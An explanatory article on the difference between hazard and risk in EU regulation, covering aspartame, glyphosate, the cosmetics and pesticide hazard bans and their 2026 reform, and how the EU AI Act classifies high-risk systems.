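# Hazard versus risk in regulation

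## What is the difference between a hazard and a risk?

In the regulation of chemicals, food and consumer products, a hazard is something that can cause harm. A risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity. Risk depends on exposure, which is the contact that people or the environment have with the hazard. Bleach is a hazard wherever it is kept, but an open bottle next to a toddler poses a much greater risk than one locked in a cupboard.

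The difference matters to regulators because lawmakers can base restrictions on either one. A government may restrict a substance as soon as scientists establish that it can cause cancer, or it may wait for an estimate of how likely people are to fall ill at the doses they actually encounter. Companies, campaigners and public agencies have long argued over which approach is right, mostly about chemicals, and lawmakers now use the same terms for artificial intelligence.

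### Definitions

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002), usually known as the General Food Law, defines both words in Article 3. A hazard is a biological, chemical or physical agent in food or animal feed, or a condition of the food or feed, "with the potential to cause an adverse health effect". Risk is "a function of" the probability and severity of such an effect resulting from a hazard. The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines risk in much the same way. The phrase "a function of" is loose enough that nobody has to multiply probability by severity, or even put numbers on them.

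Article 3 requires a risk assessment to include an exposure assessment but does not define exposure. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU on food risks, defines exposure in the glossary notes to *Glyphosate*, its web page on the weedkiller, as the concentration or amount of a substance that a person, population or ecosystem takes in, at a given frequency over a given time.

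Official definitions differ slightly. The UK government's Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) published a glossary of risk terms in 2021 because several definitions of "risk", "hazard" and "harm" were in use and its staff needed a single set. After polling a panel of its own experts and then a panel of outside academics, it defined a hazard as "a potential source of harm", which covers processes, buildings and activities as well as substances. It defined risk as a function of the level of the hazard and the likelihood that it will cause harm. The level of a hazard depends on how bad the harm could be and how many people it could reach. So OPSS counts severity as part of the hazard, while the food law brings severity in only at the stage of risk. The end result is similar, but two people working from the two texts could disagree about whether calling something "a very serious hazard"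 is already a claim about risk.

System safety engineers, for example in aviation, use "hazard" to mean a dangerous state of a whole system, such as two aircraft flying closer together than the minimum safe distance. Both aircraft may be working properly. The European disputes over bans are based instead on the chemical sense, in which a hazard is a property of a thing.

### From hazard to risk in four steps

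The European Union's food law divides a risk assessment into four steps, which toxicologists follow well beyond food:

1. *Hazard identification.* Can the substance cause this kind of harm at all? The evidence comes from animal experiments, studies of people who have come into contact with the substance, and laboratory work on how it acts in cells.
2. *Hazard characterisation.* How does the effect change with the dose? A common method takes the highest dose at which test animals showed no adverse effect and divides it by 100: a factor of ten because humans may be more sensitive than the animals, and another ten because some humans are more sensitive than others. If 4,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day does nothing to a rat, the limit for people comes out at 40. For a food additive, this limit is the acceptable daily intake, the amount a person can consume every day for a lifetime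 without appreciable risk.
3. *Exposure assessment.* How much do people really take in, how often, and by what route?
4. *Risk characterisation.* Given the dose-effect relation and the exposure, how likely is harm, and how serious?

Two of the four steps in a risk assessment therefore deal with hazard. Someone who calls for "risk instead of hazard" is asking regulators to go on to the last two steps, but regulators still have to complete the first two.

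A limit of this kind makes sense only if some dose is low enough to be harmless. Food Packaging Forum, which publishes information on the chemicals in food packaging, notes that scientists think such a dose exists for most chemicals. Mutagens are different because they damage DNA directly. Regulators restrict some of them for that property alone, assuming that the damage is a critical first step towards cancer. Whether assessors can calculate a safe dose therefore depends on what kind of hazard they believe they have found.

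After the four steps, risk managers decide what to do. The food law assigns them this decision and keeps it separate from the assessment. They weigh the policy options, consult the people affected and may consider legitimate factors other than the science. A risk assessment can estimate the chance of harm at one in a million, but the managers decide whether that chance is acceptable.

### Two formulas

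The textbook way to put a number on risk is to add up every possible outcome, each weighted by its probability:

expected harm = (p₁ × s₁) + (p₂ × s₂) + … + (pₙ × sₙ)

Each p is the probability of one outcome, and each s is its severity in a common unit. Suppose working with a solvent for a year carries a 1 in 100 chance of an illness that causes one lost working day, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of an injury that causes 200. The expected harm is 0.01 × 1 plus 0.0001 × 200, or 0.03 working days a year, two thirds of it from the rare injury.

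A calculation like this treats a frequent nuisance and a rare disaster as equal whenever their products are the same. Many people don't see them as equal, and regulators don't have to either. OPSS says that officials may consider, once the assessment is done, whether a risk comes from a high level of hazard or a high likelihood of harm.

For most chemicals nobody knows the probabilities well enough to fill in the sum. Toxicologists fall back on a simpler comparison:

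ratio = estimated daily exposure ÷ acceptable daily intake

A result below 1 means that exposure is within the limit. This figure is usually called the "hazard quotient", a misleading name because it rises and falls with exposure and so describes risk. A ratio of 0.5 means that exposure is half the limit, not that there is a 50% chance of harm. At a ratio of 2, people have used up part of the safety margin, which may or may not make anyone ill.

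### Aspartame: two verdicts on the same day

In July 2023 two expert bodies published findings on aspartame, a sweetener used since the 1980s in diet drinks, chewing gum and many other products. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the cancer agency of the World Health Organization (WHO), classed aspartame as "possibly carcinogenic to humans". JECFA, a committee on food additives that the WHO runs jointly with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, left the acceptable daily intake unchanged at up to 40 mg per kilogram of body weight. Both findings appear in their joint press release, *Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released* (2023).

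IARC had convened 25 independent experts from 12 countries in Lyon that June, according to IARC and JECFA's *Summary of findings of the evaluation of aspartame*. They found limited evidence that aspartame causes a type of liver cancer in humans, and limited evidence of cancer in animals and of a mechanism. They therefore placed it in Group 2B, the third highest of four levels. The levels reflect the strength of the evidence rather than the potency of the substance, so tobacco smoke and processed meat can share IARC's top group even though they are far from equally dangerous.

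JECFA's number is a daily dose of 40 mg per kilogram of body weight, so the limit for an adult who weighs 70 kg is 2,800 mg a day. Assuming no aspartame from other food, the adult would have to drink more than 9 cans of a diet soft drink with 300 mg of aspartame per can, or more than 14 cans of one with 200 mg, to exceed the limit. A child who weighs 20 kg has a limit of 800 mg and would exceed it with the third 300 mg can, although aspartame's Group 2B label is the same for the child and the adult.

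IARC assessed whether aspartame can cause cancer, and JECFA assessed whether it will at a given dose. But according to the press release, JECFA also reviewed the evidence on cancer in animals and humans, and concluded that a link between consuming aspartame and cancer in humans was "not convincing". That is close to a view on the hazard itself, and a somewhat more sceptical one than IARC's. JECFA needed some such view, because it would have had trouble defending any acceptable daily intake if it had decided that aspartame causes cancer by damaging DNA.

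### Glyphosate: a disagreement about the hazard itself

The distinction between hazard and risk does not explain the disagreement over glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup. In 2015 IARC classed it as "probably carcinogenic to humans", and later that year EFSA concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer. Fox News' *Mixed message on weed killer reflects reality of scientific uncertainty* reported at the time that specialists thought both were likely to be right in their own contexts, because IARC was describing hazard and EFSA risk. This became the standard explanation. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment, BfR, also stresses that IARC's analysis is "purely hazard-based", but adds that IARC and the EU use different classification systems.

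But the EU also has an agency that looks at hazard alone, and it too disagrees with IARC. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) classifies substances by their intrinsic properties, and EFSA then assesses the risk from exposure. ECHA's *Explanatory note on an opinion proposing harmonised classification and labelling*, on the opinion that its Committee for Risk Assessment adopted in March 2017, states that the committee, despite its name, evaluated hazards and did not address the risks from using glyphosate products. The committee still found no case for classifying glyphosate as a carcinogen, and ECHA (2022) reports the same conclusion from a second review in May 2022. The difference between hazard and risk therefore does not fully explain the disagreement with IARC.

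The committee and IARC disagree about which evidence to count and how to read it. The committee had seven long-term studies in rats and five in mice. In the mice it saw more kidney tumours in high-dose males in three studies, more tumours of the blood vessels in two, and more malignant lymphomas in four. None of these increases was statistically significant when the committee compared a dose group directly with the untreated animals. Several were significant on a trend test, which checks whether tumours become more common as the dose goes up. The committee gave more weight to the lack of a clear dose-response pattern and to most of the figures being within the range seen in untreated animals. IARC's experts had counted positive trends for kidney and blood-vessel tumours in male mice as part of the evidence that glyphosate causes cancer in animals.

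The human data were also open to interpretation. ECHA's note describes a large American study that followed people over time and found no association with cancer. Studies that compared patients with healthy people found weak associations, especially with non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. The committee could not rule out chance, bias or the effect of other pesticides as explanations.

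The two bodies also examined slightly different things. According to GreenFacts, a website that summarises scientific reports, EFSA says the main difference was that IARC looked at glyphosate and the commercial mixtures that contain it, while EFSA considered only the active substance. IARC, according to the same summary, argues that many regulatory agencies rely primarily on industry data. ECHA accepts that companies commissioned most of the studies it uses, and explains that EU law makes companies responsible for showing that their substances are safe.

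The committee gave less weight to tumours at doses above 4,000 mg per kilogram a day because it considered such doses excessive. This complicates the definitions too, because experts have to consider the doses given to the rats when deciding whether a hazard exists, even though they leave out how much of the substance people are actually exposed to.

In 2025 the Ramazzini Institute, a cancer research centre in Bologna, published a study of rats that had received glyphosate in drinking water from before birth until the age of two. The study reported increases in several kinds of malignant tumour, some at doses that EU agencies regard as safe. The European Commission asked ECHA and EFSA to evaluate the results. Henderson reports in *EU Reaffirms Stance That Glyphosate is Not Carcinogenic After Considering New Data* that on 8 September 2026 ECHA's committee decided the results did not change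 its conclusion that glyphosate is not carcinogenic. The committee had not yet published its full reasoning. The EU's approval of glyphosate runs until 15 December 2033.

Elsewhere the matter is less settled, and the argument is still about step one, whether glyphosate can cause cancer. HSE's *Public consultation opens on the renewal assessment of glyphosate in Great Britain* (2026) announced on 3 December that the British regulator was taking comments on its draft assessment and had extended the current approval to 29 December 2027. A trade agreement will bring Great Britain into line with the EU's decisions from about March 2028 anyway. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency's pesticide office maintains that glyphosate has no link to cancer. A campaign group's press release, Center for Biological Diversity's *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026), publicised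 three government analyses from November that concluded otherwise. Within days, Health Nerd's *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn't Cause Cancer* (2026) replied that the documents contained no new data and gave little support for a link.

### How people use the two words

People tend to confuse hazard and risk in public discussion. According to the summary of PBS News' *Does this weed killer cause cancer?* (2026), one side holds that glyphosate is "safe and not carcinogenic when used as instructed". Following the instructions can affect whether a substance is safe, but not whether it is a carcinogen in the sense that IARC and ECHA use.

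Specialists also understand the two words differently. In *The Distinction Between Risk and Hazard*, Scheer, Benighaus and colleagues (2014) asked 53 experts in Germany, from public authorities, industry, and environmental and consumer organisations, how they understood and used them. The answers varied widely with the expert's position, including who was responsible for avoiding the hazard, who had money at stake, and who saw themselves as a watchdog. The researchers grouped the resulting misunderstandings into semantic, conceptual, strategic and control problems.

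With 53 participants in one country, the study can't show how common each usage is. The word "strategic" is still worth taking seriously, because it implies that clearer definitions would remove only part of the confusion. A company whose product has a cancer label can know the definitions and still have good reason to emphasize low exposure, as can a campaign group that wants the product gone and emphasizes the label.

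### Three kinds of rule

Rules can also be hazard-based or risk-based, depending on what triggers them. For example, manufacturers might use a carcinogenic dye both in toys and inside sealed factory equipment.

A *hazard-based rule* applies because of the hazardous property alone, without an estimate of actual exposure. Once the authorities classify the dye as a carcinogen, the rule bans it from both the toys and the sealed equipment. EU pesticide law contains a rule of this type, with narrow exceptions, which is why ECHA's opinion on glyphosate mattered so much.

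A *generic risk approach* restricts a whole class of hazardous substances in a whole class of uses. Lawmakers might ban all carcinogens from toys, but not from factory equipment, because children put toys in their mouths. They consider exposure only once, for the entire category, so a manufacturer cannot argue that its own toy releases almost none of the carcinogen.

Under a *risk-based rule*, the outcome depends on an estimate of the probability and severity of harm in use. For a dye in a toy, someone has to measure how much dye comes off, work out how much a child would swallow, and compare the result with a limit. The same dye may be allowed in one toy and banned from another. JECFA's acceptable daily intake for aspartame can serve as the limit in such a rule.

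A single law can contain both risk-based and hazard-based rules. The European Union's food law is normally based on risk analysis, but Article 7 lets authorities act when they have identified a possible harm and the science remains uncertain. These measures must be provisional and proportionate, and the authorities must review them within a reasonable time. In effect, officials may act on a suspected hazard until they can carry out a fuller risk assessment.

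"Risk-based regulation" also has a broader meaning. OPSS uses the phrase for an approach in which regulators consider risk in decisions at every level and use risk assessments to set priorities. An agency can be risk-based in that sense while enforcing a hazard-based ban, for instance by first inspecting the importers most likely to break it.

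## Should a substance be banned for its hazard alone?

Two EU laws, one on pesticides and one on cosmetics, come close to banning substances for their hazard alone. Under both, a substance's hazard triggers the ban, and exposure matters only in deciding whether to grant an exception.

### The pesticide ban

A company that wants to sell a pesticide in the EU first needs approval for its active substance, the ingredient that kills the pest or weed. Under Regulation 1107/2009, some properties rule out approval however low the risk to farm workers or consumers might be. The Commission may not approve:

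- a mutagen of category 1A or 1B;
- a carcinogen or reproductive toxicant of category 1A or 1B, unless exposure is negligible;
- a substance that disrupts hormones in ways that may harm people, unless exposure is negligible;
- certain pollutants that break down very slowly and build up in living things.

Exposure counts as "negligible" only if growers use the product in a closed system or in other conditions that exclude contact with people, and residues in food don't exceed a default limit, normally 0.01 mg per kilogram. A company therefore can't avoid a ban on a carcinogen by showing that spraying exposes farm workers to a tenth of a safe dose.

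A second exception lets the Commission approve some of these substances for up to five years if nothing else can contain a serious danger to crops. Known human carcinogens don't qualify, nor do presumed carcinogens for which scientists can't identify a safe dose.

A substance that passes these tests still needs an ordinary risk assessment, so the hazard criteria work as a filter. In December 2025 the Commission proposed letting most pesticide approvals run without an end date, and that proposal is still pending.

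### The cosmetics ban

The European Commission, acting on an opinion from ECHA's Committee for Risk Assessment, classifies a substance as carcinogenic, mutagenic or toxic for reproduction (CMR) under the EU's law on classifying and labelling chemicals. This classification triggers Article 15 of Regulation 1223/2009, which prohibits the substance in any cosmetic product at any dose. The Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) describes this prohibition as "almost automatic".

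Exposure comes back only if a company seeks a derogation. For a category 2 substance, meaning a suspected CMR, the company needs a finding of safety from the Scientific Committee on Consumer Safety (SCCS), which advises the Commission. For categories 1A and 1B, the 2009 law set four conditions, all of which the company had to meet:

1. The substance complies with food safety requirements.
2. No suitable alternative exists.
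3. The application is for a particular use in a type of product, with a known exposure.
4. The SCCS finds the substance safe, counting exposure from sources other than cosmetics.

The last two conditions amount to a risk assessment. The company has to show how much of the substance is in the product, how much people apply, how often, and whether they are likely to swallow or inhale any. Exposure also depends on whether the product stays on the skin all day, like a cream, or is rinsed off, like a shampoo.

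A company can show that a substance is safe and still fail the second condition. The SCCS judged zinc pyrithione, an anti-dandruff agent, safe in shampoo at concentrations up to 1%. The Commission banned it anyway, because nobody had shown that no suitable alternative existed.

### The 2025–26 reform

The cosmetics bans on zinc pyrithione and the fragrance ingredient Lilial took effect in March 2022. Manufacturers complained that they had only three months to adapt. The complaint was partly fair, because a company that had asked for a derogation might learn only in the last few months that its request had failed. But companies get 18 months between a new classification and the date it applies, and the Commission timed the bans to start on that date.

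Pressure grew when ECHA's committee turned to substances found in plants. In 2024 it issued an opinion on a proposal to classify p-cymene as toxic to reproduction. P-cymene makes up about 20% of thyme oil and 0.5% of lemon oil, and is also found in carrots and oranges. According to the European Commission, more than 70% of cosmetics sold in the EU contain fragrances, and over 85% of those include ingredients that such bans could affect. Together, these figures imply that bans could affect about 60% of all cosmetics. This is an upper limit because it was unclear whether a ban on one constituent also covered the plant oil containing it.

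In July 2025 the Commission proposed longer phase-outs, easier derogations and an explicit exemption for plant extracts, on which the SCCS would give an opinion. It also proposed ending the automatic ban for substances that are CMRs only when swallowed or inhaled. Alcohol, for example, harms unborn children when their mothers drink it, but people put the alcohol in perfume on their skin. The Commission accepted that people swallow a little lipstick and breathe in some spray, and it would have asked the SCCS to check such products.

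The staff document states that a substance of this kind "does not create a hazard for human health". Under the EU's definitions, the right word was "risk", because the substance could still cause cancer. The Commission's point was that cosmetics rarely expose people by the route that can cause it.

Industry groups presented the plan's changes to derogations as clarifications in NATRUE's *Joint industry QA on Omnibus VI* (2026). The European consumer organisation BEUC warned in *European Commission rolls back consumer protection against harmful chemicals in cosmetics* (2025) that the changes could greatly increase exposure to dangerous chemicals. HEAL (2025), a health and environment campaign group, calculated that companies could keep selling products containing a newly classified substance for nearly five years.

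The Council of the European Union's *Mandate for Negotiations with the European Parliament* (2025) shows that national governments removed the exemption for swallowed and inhaled substances. National Law Review reported that Parliament's two lead negotiators favoured a compromise that would keep those substances under the ban but let a company obtain a derogation on safety grounds without showing that no alternative existed.

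In the final deal of June 2026 both institutions refused the exemption, according to the European Parliament's *Chemicals*. They also shortened the Commission's proposed phase-out, which would have given companies 12 months to stop supplying new stock and 24 months to clear the shelves. The agreed periods depend on why the ban applies:

| Situation | Stop supplying new stock | Stop all sales |
|---|---|---|
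| No derogation requested | 6 months | 12 months |
| Derogation refused because the use is unsafe | 3 months | 9 months |
| Derogation refused because an alternative exists | 24 months | 36 months |

The hazard still triggers the ban, but the time a company gets now depends on an assessment of risk. The phase-out also starts only once the Commission has decided on the request, and the Council's mandate allowed up to 24 months after classification for that decision. On that timetable, a product that the SCCS considered safe could stay on sale for five years, about the same period HEAL had objected to, and one it considered unsafe could stay on sale for almost three.

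Parliament approved the law on 22 October 2026 by 477 votes to 59, with 41 abstentions, according to Premium Beauty News' *EU* (2026). Premium Beauty News gives the deadline for requesting a derogation as three months from the new classification, while Parliament's June press release gives 12. EU governments approved the law in November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety* (2026), and publication was due by the end of the year.

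The Commission estimated that its original package would save industry at least €363 million a year. That figure also covers chemical labels and fertilisers, so it doesn't measure the cost of the cosmetics ban alone. The Commission had also planned a broader revision of REACH, the EU's main law on industrial chemicals, but dropped it in April 2026.

### Titanium dioxide and "intrinsic" properties

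Both bans rely on the idea that a hazard is intrinsic, meaning it belongs to the substance and not to the circumstances of its use. A long court case over titanium dioxide, the white pigment in paint and many sunscreens, shows how hard it is to tell whether a hazard is intrinsic.

In 2020 the European Commission classified certain titanium dioxide powders as suspected carcinogens when inhaled. The main evidence was a study in which rats developed lung tumours after breathing in more dust than their lungs could clear. Companies that make and use the pigment sued, and the EU's General Court annulled the classification in November 2022.

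The first was about how ECHA's committee had calculated the fullness of the rats' lungs in the study. It used the density of single particles, but the particles clump together with gaps between them, so the same weight takes up more space. By leaving this out, the committee could have underestimated how overloaded the lungs were, and therefore overestimated how relevant the tumours were to ordinary doses.

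The second ground concerned the definition of a hazard. The General Court held that the danger came from the size, physical state and quantity of the particles in the lung, not from an intrinsic property of titanium dioxide. France and the Commission appealed. In August 2025 the Court of Justice upheld the annulment because of the committee's handling of the study, which was enough by itself to justify annulment. The General Court's narrow reading of "intrinsic" therefore has no clear backing from the higher court.

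The narrow reading would be awkward to apply generally, because asbestos causes cancer largely through the shape and durability of its fibres, and the EU lists it as a known human carcinogen. But on the opposite reading, nearly everything would share the hazard, since almost any fine dust might harm a rat that inhales enough of it, and the hazard would then be useless for deciding what to ban. Even a hazard-based ban therefore depends on some judgement about exposure, because someone has to decide which doses count, as with glyphosate, and here also which physical forms, before calling the substance hazardous.

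### Löfstedt and his critics

The academic dispute took shape with *Risk versus Hazard* (2011), for which the risk researcher Ragnar Löfstedt interviewed 45 regulators, policy makers and industry representatives in eight EU member states and at the European Commission. He found no clear consensus on when to regulate by hazard and when by risk. Britain leaned more towards risk than Sweden did, and agencies within the same country disagreed. The interviews are good evidence of inconsistency among officials, but they can't show which approach protects people better. His categories of interviewees also didn't include campaign groups.

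His two cases were bisphenol A, a chemical used to make hard plastics, and deca-BDE, a flame retardant. EFSA reviewed bisphenol A in 2010 and left its safe daily limit unchanged, but in November of that year EU governments backed a ban on its use in baby bottles. The Commission completed a risk assessment of deca-BDE in 2002 and in 2005 exempted it from a ban on similar flame retardants in electronics. Parliament challenged the exemption, and the Court of Justice struck it down in 2008.

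Jørgensen (2011), writing from Parliament's environment committee in *How Chemicals Are Regulated in the European Union*, replied that Löfstedt had paid too little attention to uncertainty, because regulators often can't calculate the exact risk from a chemical. Leonelli (2022), in *Transatlantic Divergencies in the Regulation of Uncertain Risks*, argues that Europe and America both regulate risks, and rejects the contrast between a hazard-based Europe and a risk-based America. In her view, they differ in how they treat uncertainty and how much protection they aim for, and these choices are not purely scientific. American regulators tend to want firm proof of harm and to weigh costs against benefits, while European regulators may act earlier and accept less risk.

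The pesticide law partly supports Leonelli's argument, since most substances still go through a full risk assessment. But a practical difference remains, because a company whose substance fails the hazard test has very little room to argue about exposure. Löfstedt's side objects to this.

### The case against hazard bans

The most familiar objection to such bans is that dose matters. CMR categories, like IARC's groups, don't rank substances by potency. *Hazard and risk in EU chemicals legislation*, a June 2026 paper by the campaign group ChemSec, answers that carcinogens can cause harm at any level. That is too sweeping, because scientists accept safe doses for some carcinogens, and the pesticide law treats those more leniently in an emergency. The argument is much stronger for mutagens, which is a reason to ban them more strictly than other CMR substances.

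Hazard bans also remove harmless uses, and zinc pyrithione in shampoo may have been one. Derogations are meant to prevent this, but they take time. The Council's mandate puts the SCCS's safety assessment alone at a minimum of 12 months, followed by at least two months of notification to the World Trade Organization and three months of scrutiny by Parliament and Council. Large manufacturers can wait and pay for the data, but small ones may drop the ingredient without anyone learning whether its use was safe.

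Banning a substance also affects what companies use instead. Companies replaced deca-BDE in many products with DBDPE, a closely related compound that does much the same job. In November 2025 ECHA added DBDPE to its list of substances of very high concern because it too persists in the environment and builds up in living things. ChemSec argues that the prospect of bans pushes companies to develop safer alternatives. It may, but banning a single chemical also encourages companies to switch to the most similar one that is still legal. Restricting whole groups of similar chemicals would reduce that problem, but it would also restrict some harmless members of the group.

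### The case for hazard bans

Supporters first argue that exposure data are poor. ChemSec points out that nobody knows all the places where companies use hazardous chemicals, so an estimate of exposure across production, use, waste and recycling may be guesswork. Leonelli gives the example of farm workers, whose contact with a pesticide depends on the weather, the terrain and how well protective measures work in practice. Regulators often respond by assuming the worst case, but if they do this for every use, the result starts to resemble a hazard ban and takes longer to prepare.

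Risk assessment is also slow. ChemSec's main example is bisphenol A. EFSA set a safe daily intake of 50 micrograms per kilogram of body weight in 2006 and cut it roughly tenfold in 2015. In 2023 it concluded that consumers of all ages were taking in too much, and cut the limit by a further factor of 20,000. Germany's BfR disputed the last cut and proposed a limit 1,000 times higher, which was still far below the 2006 limit.

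The delay was real, but ChemSec overstates what it shows. EFSA lowered its limit mainly because it changed its view of the harmful dose, which is a question about the hazard. The EU did not classify bisphenol A as presumed toxic to reproduction until 2016. A ban triggered by that classification would have come before 2023, but not as early as ChemSec's "decades ago". Regulators could have banned it that early only by acting on a suspected hazard.

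Separate assessments can also miss combined exposures. People encounter many chemicals at once, and doses that are safe one at a time may do harm together. ChemSec exaggerates when it says EU law ignores this, because pesticide assessors must consider known combined effects where accepted methods exist. The gap is wider in cosmetics, where the SCCS has to count other sources of the same substance but not different substances with the same effect. A hazard ban removes one ingredient from the mixture without anyone having to work out its share of the harm, but it doesn't affect the other ingredients.

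### An invented example

Part of this disagreement is about what to do while the evidence is incomplete. The invented numbers below illustrate what the answer depends on.

Suppose there is a 0.2 probability that some use of a chemical is harmful. If it is, it will do 50 units of harm over 20 years. The use also brings 5 units of benefit over the same period. A full assessment takes four years, costs C and always gets the right answer. Harm and benefit build up evenly and stop when sales stop. There are four policies:

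- *Allow it.* The expected loss is 0.2 × 50 = 10.
- *Ban it.* Society loses the benefit, 5.
- *Sell it during the assessment.* Four years of expected harm come to 2. There is also a 0.2 chance that the assessment leads to a ban, which costs the remaining 16 years of benefit, so add 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. The total is 2.8 + C.
- *Bar it during the assessment.* Four years of lost benefit come to 1, plus the same 0.8. The total is 1.8 + C.

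Barring the use during the assessment gives the lowest loss as long as C, the cost of the assessment, is below 3.2. Above that, an outright ban gives a lower loss. The table shows how other changes affect the ranking of the options. C is 1 in every row except the last, and the lowest loss is in bold.

| Change | Allow | Ban | Sell while assessing | Bar while assessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5 | 3.8 | **2.8** |
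| Probability of harm is 0.05 | 2.5 | 5 | **1.7** | 2.2 |
| Assessment takes 16 years | 10 | **5** | 9.2 | 5.2 |
| Substitute has an expected harm of 8 | 10 | 13 | **5.1** | 5.7 |
| C is 4 | 10 | **5** | 6.8 | 5.8 |

Allowing a substance to be sold is better than banning it when the probability of harm is below 0.1, because the expected harm is then smaller than the benefit. It is also better when the substitute's expected harm is above 5. But if the assessment takes more than about nine years, allowing sale in the meantime is worse than an outright ban, even when the assessment is free. EFSA's 2023 limit for bisphenol A came 17 years after its 2006 limit.

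While a decision is pending, EU law keeps some substances off the market and lets others stay on it. A new pesticide ingredient has to stay off the market until the Commission approves it. A cosmetics company that requests a derogation under the 2026 reform can keep selling products containing the substance until the Commission decides, even though the substance is already classified as carcinogenic, mutagenic or toxic to reproduction (CMR).

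## Does the EU AI Act regulate by risk?

The EU calls its AI Act of 2024 risk-based. Article 3(2) defines risk as "the combination of the probability of an occurrence of harm and ...", much as the food law does. But the Act classifies most AI systems by their use, which rarely requires anyone to estimate a probability. Software that screens job applicants falls under strict rules because of that use, however well it works.

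The Act covers harms to health, safety and fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, like those behind ChatGPT, and these rules depend on what the models can do.

### How the Act sorts AI systems

Article 5 bans some practices without requiring proof that a particular system is likely to cause harm. For example, employers may not use AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Other bans depend on the likelihood of harm. A system that exploits people's age, disability or poverty to distort their behaviour is illegal only if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

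*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider, meaning a company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market, breaks these bans if it intends the system to generate such material, or if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider's safeguards are inadequate. An image generator is therefore not illegal just because someone could misuse it.

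Below the bans come high-risk systems, which companies may sell if they meet a set of requirements. Some are safety components of products that already need an outside inspection, such as medical devices. The rest appear in Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas:

- biometrics;
- critical infrastructure;
- education;
- employment;
- essential services, such as welfare benefits and credit;
- law enforcement;
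- migration and border control;
- courts and elections.

A provider can escape the high-risk label under Article 6(3) if its system "does not pose a significant risk of harm". According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, this applies when the system does one of four things:

1. It performs a narrow procedural task.
2. It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
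3. It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
4. It does preparatory work for an assessment in one of the listed areas.

All four conditions describe the system's task, and none mentions a probability. The provider must record its reasoning, including which condition applies and why the system does no profiling, as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) explains. It must also register the system in an EU database. On the most natural reading, a provider can't use Article 6(3) if its system fits none of the four conditions, even with excellent evidence that the system is safe. The Commission may add conditions if it has reliable evidence that other listed systems pose no significant risk.

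Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to estimate risk. They must identify what could go wrong, including through foreseeable misuse, evaluate how serious the risks are, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. Article 9 doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) notes that neither the Commission's original impact assessment nor its recent guidelines give a specific method for calculating risk.

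The 2026 amendments left the definition of risk and the basic structure alone, but postponed the high-risk rules:

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Original bans in Article 5 | 2 February 2025 |
| New bans on sexual images and abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The Annex III rules were due to start in August 2026 but were delayed, partly because the technical standards meant to help providers comply were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of these standards, on quality management, was ready.

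Most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until the provider significantly changes their design. A CV-screening tool launched in November 2027 could therefore avoid Article 9 for years, while a rival's identical tool launched in January 2028 would have to comply, even though the launch date has no bearing on risk.

### A CV-screening tool with 20 applicants or a million

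Suppose a bakery uses an AI tool to screen 20 job applicants, and a multinational uses the same tool to screen a million. The tool scores each CV by how well the applicant is likely to do the job. Each applicant has a 1 in 200 chance of being wrongly rejected because of bias in the tool's training data. The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the errors are independent.

| | Bakery | Multinational |
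|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 20 | 1,000,000 |
| Chance of harm to each applicant | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Expected wrongful rejections | 0.1 | 5,000 |
| Chance of at least one | about 10% | almost 100% |

Annex III treats the two uses alike. The European Commission's *Employment* page lists automated job matching and ranking tools as high-risk. *Employment Spotlight*, law firm McCann FitzGerald's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, describes tools that score or shortlist candidates from their CVs, where the scores are the main input to the decision. The number of candidates doesn't affect the classification.

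A regulator with time to inspect only the bakery or the multinational should clearly choose the multinational, where the expected number of victims is 50,000 times higher. There is still a decent argument for ignoring the number of applicants, because each applicant has the same right not to suffer discrimination, and the same chance of suffering it, at either employer.

The tool's provider might try to claim the exemption in Article 6(3), arguing that the tool only does preparatory work for a human recruiter. This would probably fail. According to Cuatrecasas, another law firm, a system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation isn't doing preparatory work. The European Commission also rules out the exemption for a system that recommends candidates, because its recommendations directly affect which candidates employers see.

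Even if the provider won that argument and the owner read all 20 CVs herself, the bakery's tool would still count as high-risk, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. EU data protection law defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate things about a person, including performance at work, and the tool does this.

A simpler tool that only converts CVs into a standard format could qualify for the exemption for narrow procedural tasks, even with a million applicants, because the exemption depends on what the tool does. These examples could still change, because the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* were open for comment until 23 July 2026 and were still a draft in September.

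The provider, not the bakery or the multinational, therefore makes the first real estimate of risk under Article 9, after the tool counts as high-risk. The provider has to decide whether to look at the 0.5% or the 5,000.

### Are the categories based on risk?

Critics of the Act object that its categories are too rigid. Annex III can cover a harmless tool because of the area where people use it, and the provider then has to show that an exemption applies. A health app that doesn't legally count as a medical device may fall outside the high-risk rules, even if bad advice from it could make people ill. The Commission can add uses to Annex III, but only within the eight existing areas.

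The evidence behind the list is also thin. When the Commission proposed the law in 2021, it acknowledged that representative evidence of harm from AI was scarce, and it relied heavily on public consultations. Parliament and national governments then added categories during negotiations, with little explanation. The European Union bans carcinogens from cosmetics only after a scientific committee has reviewed the studies, but no comparable body reviewed the uses in Annex III.

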